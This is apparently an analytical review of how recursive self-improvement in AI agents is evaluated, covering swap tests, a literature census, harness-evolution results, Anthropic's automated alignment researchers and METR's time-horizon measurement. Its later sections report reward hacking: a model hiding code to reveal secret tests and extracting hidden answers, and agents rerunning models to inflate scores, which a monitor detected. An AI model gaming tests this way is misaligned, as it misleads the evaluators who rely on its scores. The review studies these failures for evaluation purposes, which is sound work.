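Chen and colleagues illustrate the problem with two systems, A and B, that both score zero. A might be a coding agent with no useful skills, and B a capable agent that saves every repair in the wrong folder. Any proposer gains 0.1 from A and 0.8 from B. If the earlier proposer worked on A and the later one on B, the developers have only these results:

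| Starting system | Earlier proposer | Later proposer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | Not observed |
| B | Not observed | 0.8 |

The later proposer appears better by 0.7, although the two are equally good. The developers would see the same results if the earlier proposer raised either system's score by 0.1 and the later one raised either system's score by 0.8. Matching the starting scores doesn't help distinguish these cases, because both systems started at zero.

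Chen and colleagues prove that further runs cannot settle the question if each system always has the same proposer, because those runs only add observations of the system-proposer pairs that the loop produces. The proof does not cover loops in which the same system sometimes gets different proposers by chance.

Developers can get the missing observations from a swap test. They make two copies of one agent, have the earlier proposer improve one and the later proposer improve the other, and audit both results. In MetaRSI, the updated proposer added 7.2 points to a copy of a released system, while the original proposer added 4.9 with the same budget.

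Whether a system gets better at making improvements can depend on the language model it uses. STOP, a program that rewrites its own code for improving programs, became a better improver with GPT-4 but not with GPT-3.5 or Mixtral. A swap test, which compares different agents in the role of proposer, can also be inconclusive. In AIDE², an evolved agent and a human-engineered one each served as the proposer in three runs and reached scores of 0.780 and 0.782, respectively.

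Many researchers instead compare a run in which the proposer can change with one in which it stays fixed. This shows whether changing the proposer improves results over a whole run, which may be all a developer needs to know. But the two runs soon produce different systems, so the comparison doesn't show that a later proposer would do better than an earlier one if both started from the same system. To show that improvements compound, researchers need several swap tests in which the later proposer's advantage grows. An accelerating score isn't enough, because the run may have moved from systems like A to systems like B.

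### What published studies report

In October 2026, Chen and colleagues searched the preprint server arXiv for titles and abstracts containing "recursive self-improvement" or a close variant. Of the 173 records they found, 114 were studies that ran an improvement loop, evaluated the result and claimed an improvement. The table covers the 90 of these studies that called their own system recursive self-improvement.

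| Evidence | Studies that reported it |
|---|---|
| Final test on tasks unused for selection | 54 of 90 (60%) |
| Audits during the run, among studies claiming accumulating gains | 27 of 45 (60%) |
| Two or more audited runs of the whole loop | 20 of 90 (22%) |
| Comparison with an equal budget | 33 of 90 (37%) |
| Shuffled feedback or a similar control | 17 of 90 (19%) |
| Same-start comparison with an equal budget, among studies claiming a better proposer | 4 of 26 (15%) |

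Another 27 studies tested on tasks beyond those used in development but did not clearly separate testing from selection. Fourteen also used the test tasks to make choices, such as which version to report. Five held out tasks for only part of their main result, and eight did not explain how testing and selection were related.

Repeated runs are probably scarce largely because they are expensive, since a single run may involve training models or thousands of agent attempts. The shortage of swap tests has more to do with experimental design. Of the 26 studies that claimed a better proposer, 23 reported a related comparison, and the new process did better in 22 of them. But seven compared a changing proposer with a fixed one, and nine made other comparisons, such as with a different method. Three used the same starting point but did not state that the budgets were equal.

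Human coding gives lower figures than the census. Among the 22 of the 90 studies in the human-coded sample, 45 per cent tested on tasks that had not been used for selection and 14 per cent audited two or more reruns. The two differences seem to have different causes.

The over-generous language model assistant described earlier is probably the main cause of the gap on separation from selection. It coded 66 per cent of the whole sample, which included 29 eligible studies, as having a test separate from selection, but human review lowered that figure to 41 per cent. Chen and colleagues then tightened the rules and recoded the remaining studies with the assistant's help, but nobody checked most of those codes individually. The census figures imply a rate of about 65 per cent for the 68 studies outside the sample, so the overall 60 per cent is probably too high. The sample's 45 per cent is also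 uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 27 to 65 per cent.

On reruns, the assistant's codes and the final codes differed by only one study in 29. The difference between 22 and 14 per cent, about two studies in a group of 22, therefore probably comes from which studies were in the sample. The count of four same-start comparisons comes from an independent coding, followed by a stricter rule that the starting systems must be identical.

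The search frame limits how far these figures apply. It leaves out loops described under another name, and 106 of the 173 records appeared on or after 1 September 2026, so the census mostly describes a few weeks of new preprints. Chen and colleagues also coded 20 established works from an earlier survey, 18 of them outside the search. Five of the 20 audited repeated runs, and of the eight works claiming a better proposer, only STOP had a same-start comparison. The pattern is similar, but the survey did not choose these works to be representative. The census also counts only what papers report, so a loop with no reported control may still have improved something.

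### A better harness or more attempts?

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, made an equal-budget comparison on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks. Each method had five attempts per task:

- Parallel sampling made five separate attempts with the starting harness and chose one answer.
- Sequential refinement used the same harness but gave each attempt a summary of the previous one.
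- Harness evolution edited a harness shared by all tasks after each round of attempts.

The table gives average percentages for Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini. In the last two columns, the methods could use the benchmark's own tests during the search.

| Method | Score without the tests | Main score with the tests | Tasks solved in at least one of five attempts, with the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
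| Starting harness, one attempt | 68.2 | 67.6 | – |
| Parallel sampling | 72.3 | 82.0 | 82.0 |
| Sequential refinement | 69.3 | 76.9 | 87.1 |
| Harness evolution | 67.4 | 69.7 | 79.0 |

Without the tests, harness evolution did slightly worse than a single attempt with the starting harness. With the tests, it scored 69.7 against 82.0 for parallel sampling, but the two scores measure different things. Parallel sampling used the tests to pick a passing answer from its five attempts, so its 82.0 is the share of tasks it solved at least once. The 69.7 reflects single attempts with an evolved harness. When both methods are scored on solving a task at least once in five attempts, the difference is only three points, though harness evolution still shows no advantage.

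A good harness could also justify the search over time, because developers run the search once and every later task can benefit, whereas sampling takes five attempts on each new task. Sampling also requires a way to recognise the right answer, and a customer's new bug rarely comes with a complete set of tests.

The value of an evolved harness depends on whether it works on new tasks. Wang and colleagues evolved harnesses on 45 tasks, used 10 others to choose the best one and tested it on the remaining 34. The score rose by 1.2 points for Claude Opus 4.6, did not change for GPT-5.4 and fell by 1.4 points for GPT-5.4 mini. The average across the three models was 63.2 per cent both before and after.

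Wang and colleagues interpret this as a sign of severe overfitting. But in the main experiment, the evolved harnesses had gained only 2.1 points on their own tasks, so there was little gain to lose. With 34 test tasks, chance could also hide a real gain of a few points. A budget of five allows only four edited harnesses after the starting one, whereas AIDE² tested 99 proposals. The result is a good reason to doubt short searches like this one, but it is weak evidence about longer ones.

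Editing the harness did help in long games. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of visual games whose rules the agent has to discover. On its 25 public games, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.3 when it refined its play with a fixed harness and 77.5 when it could also edit the harness, with a limit of 2,000 actions in both cases. GPT-5.6 Terra's score rose from 21.1 to 38.2. The agents wrote their own tools, including one that compared successive images. On five games from another benchmark, EdgeBench, the average gains were 13.3 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 8.5 per cent for GPT-5.4. On both benchmarks, the agent adapted its harness to each game it was scored on, so the results don't show that the edited harnesses would help elsewhere.

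### Anthropic's automated researchers

In August 2026, Anthropic reported on agents that looked for ways to train unwanted behaviour out of other language models (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*). The agents, based on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on ten problems, including deception, agreeing with users' false beliefs, and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each problem, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tried them on a small model and saw scores on three to five benchmarks.

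The score on each benchmark was the share of the gap to a perfect result that a method closed:

(new score − original score) / (1 − original score).

A model that improves from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half the gap to 1.0. The overall score was the geometric mean of these fractions across the benchmarks, so a method scored zero if any one benchmark showed no improvement.

Anthropic checked whether the methods worked on evaluations the agents had never seen, preserved the models' general abilities and worked on larger models. For all ten problems, the method with the best development score beat the untrained model on a withheld benchmark. The agents could not read the withheld data because it was in a separate user account. The researchers then used the withheld scores to choose among the leading methods, so they tested the chosen ones again with Petri, a tool that simulates conversations designed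 to provoke bad behaviour. The chosen methods did better than the untrained model for almost every problem and conversation length. Their gains on the withheld benchmark also held on models up to 4.7 times as large.

This is good evidence that the final models are better, although Claude Sonnet 4.6 both conducted and graded the Petri conversations, so the same errors could affect both steps. The withheld tests were necessary. When the agents optimised a single benchmark for resistance to hidden instructions, the winning method closed 70.9 per cent of the gap on that benchmark. On two related benchmarks it had not used, it widened the gap by 11.9 per cent on one and closed 2.0 per cent of it on the other.

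The check on general abilities was weaker than Anthropic implies when it says the methods improved the target benchmarks without degrading capabilities. According to Chen, Wen and Kirchner, scores on an instruction-following test fell for all ten chosen methods, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Because the test samples were small, the check rejected only declines larger than about 11 to 13 points. Chance could explain any one of these declines but probably not all ten, even though some of the methods shared a starting model. Chen, Wen and Kirchner acknowledge that the check rules out a collapse but doesn't show that abilities are unchanged.

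Anthropic's comparison with human researchers also needs care, and Anthropic does not treat it as a direct one. On deception, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap on average across several runs, while proposals from six researchers closed 20 per cent on average. But the figure for each agent run came from the best of about 150 scored methods, and the researchers could not test or revise their ideas. Anthropic also says that Claude's best method did 20 per cent better than the best human proposal, which implies that this proposal closed roughly 60 to 70 per cent of the gap.

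The average across runs is evidence that the gains on deception recur, at least on the development benchmarks. The agents improved other models and Claude Opus 4.8 did not change, so the study did not test whether the proposer got better. In a separate experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and closed 65 per cent of the gap, compared with 72 per cent for the released model. The 65 per cent is the best of more than 50 attempts, and it is a development score because the loop optimised the Petri score directly.

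A monitor also based on Claude Opus 4.8 found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods from the main study. In 26 of these cases, an agent reran the same model hoping to get a higher score by chance. One such rerun reached the top three, but none of the 39 became a reported method, so the detected cheating did not affect the main results.

### How to count a cheated task

In other evaluations, the result depends on how the evaluators treat cheating. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, measured the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. On one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the secret tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that contained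 the expected answer.

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | – |

Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. The comparison with other models also depends on the rule. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the lowest figure puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos.

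METR judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models, based on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

None of the three rules measures how often the model would have succeeded honestly. Counting cheated attempts as failures assumes that the model would have failed all of those tasks without cheating, and counting them as successes assumes that it would have passed them all. Discarding them assumes that the cheated tasks were otherwise like the rest, which is unlikely if the model cheats most on hard tasks.

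The choice of rule matters even more in a self-improvement loop, because a new version may cheat more than the old one. Suppose the old version of a coding agent fixes 58 of 100 bugs without cheating, cheats on 2 and fails on 40. The new version fixes 55 without cheating, cheats on 15 and fails on 30.

| Treatment of cheating | Incumbent | Candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | 58% | 55% |
| Discarded | 59% | 65% |
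| Success | 60% | 70% |

The loop would reject the candidate under the first rule and promote it under either of the others. Developers should therefore choose the rule before the run and apply it to both versions. Counting cheating as failure is the safest rule for deciding promotion because it gives the candidate no reward for detected cheating. Undetected cheating still counts as success under every rule.

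Where possible, developers can close the loophole and rerun the affected tasks with both versions to find out how many of the 15 bugs the candidate can actually repair. Both versions should receive the same instructions, because METR believes the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats.
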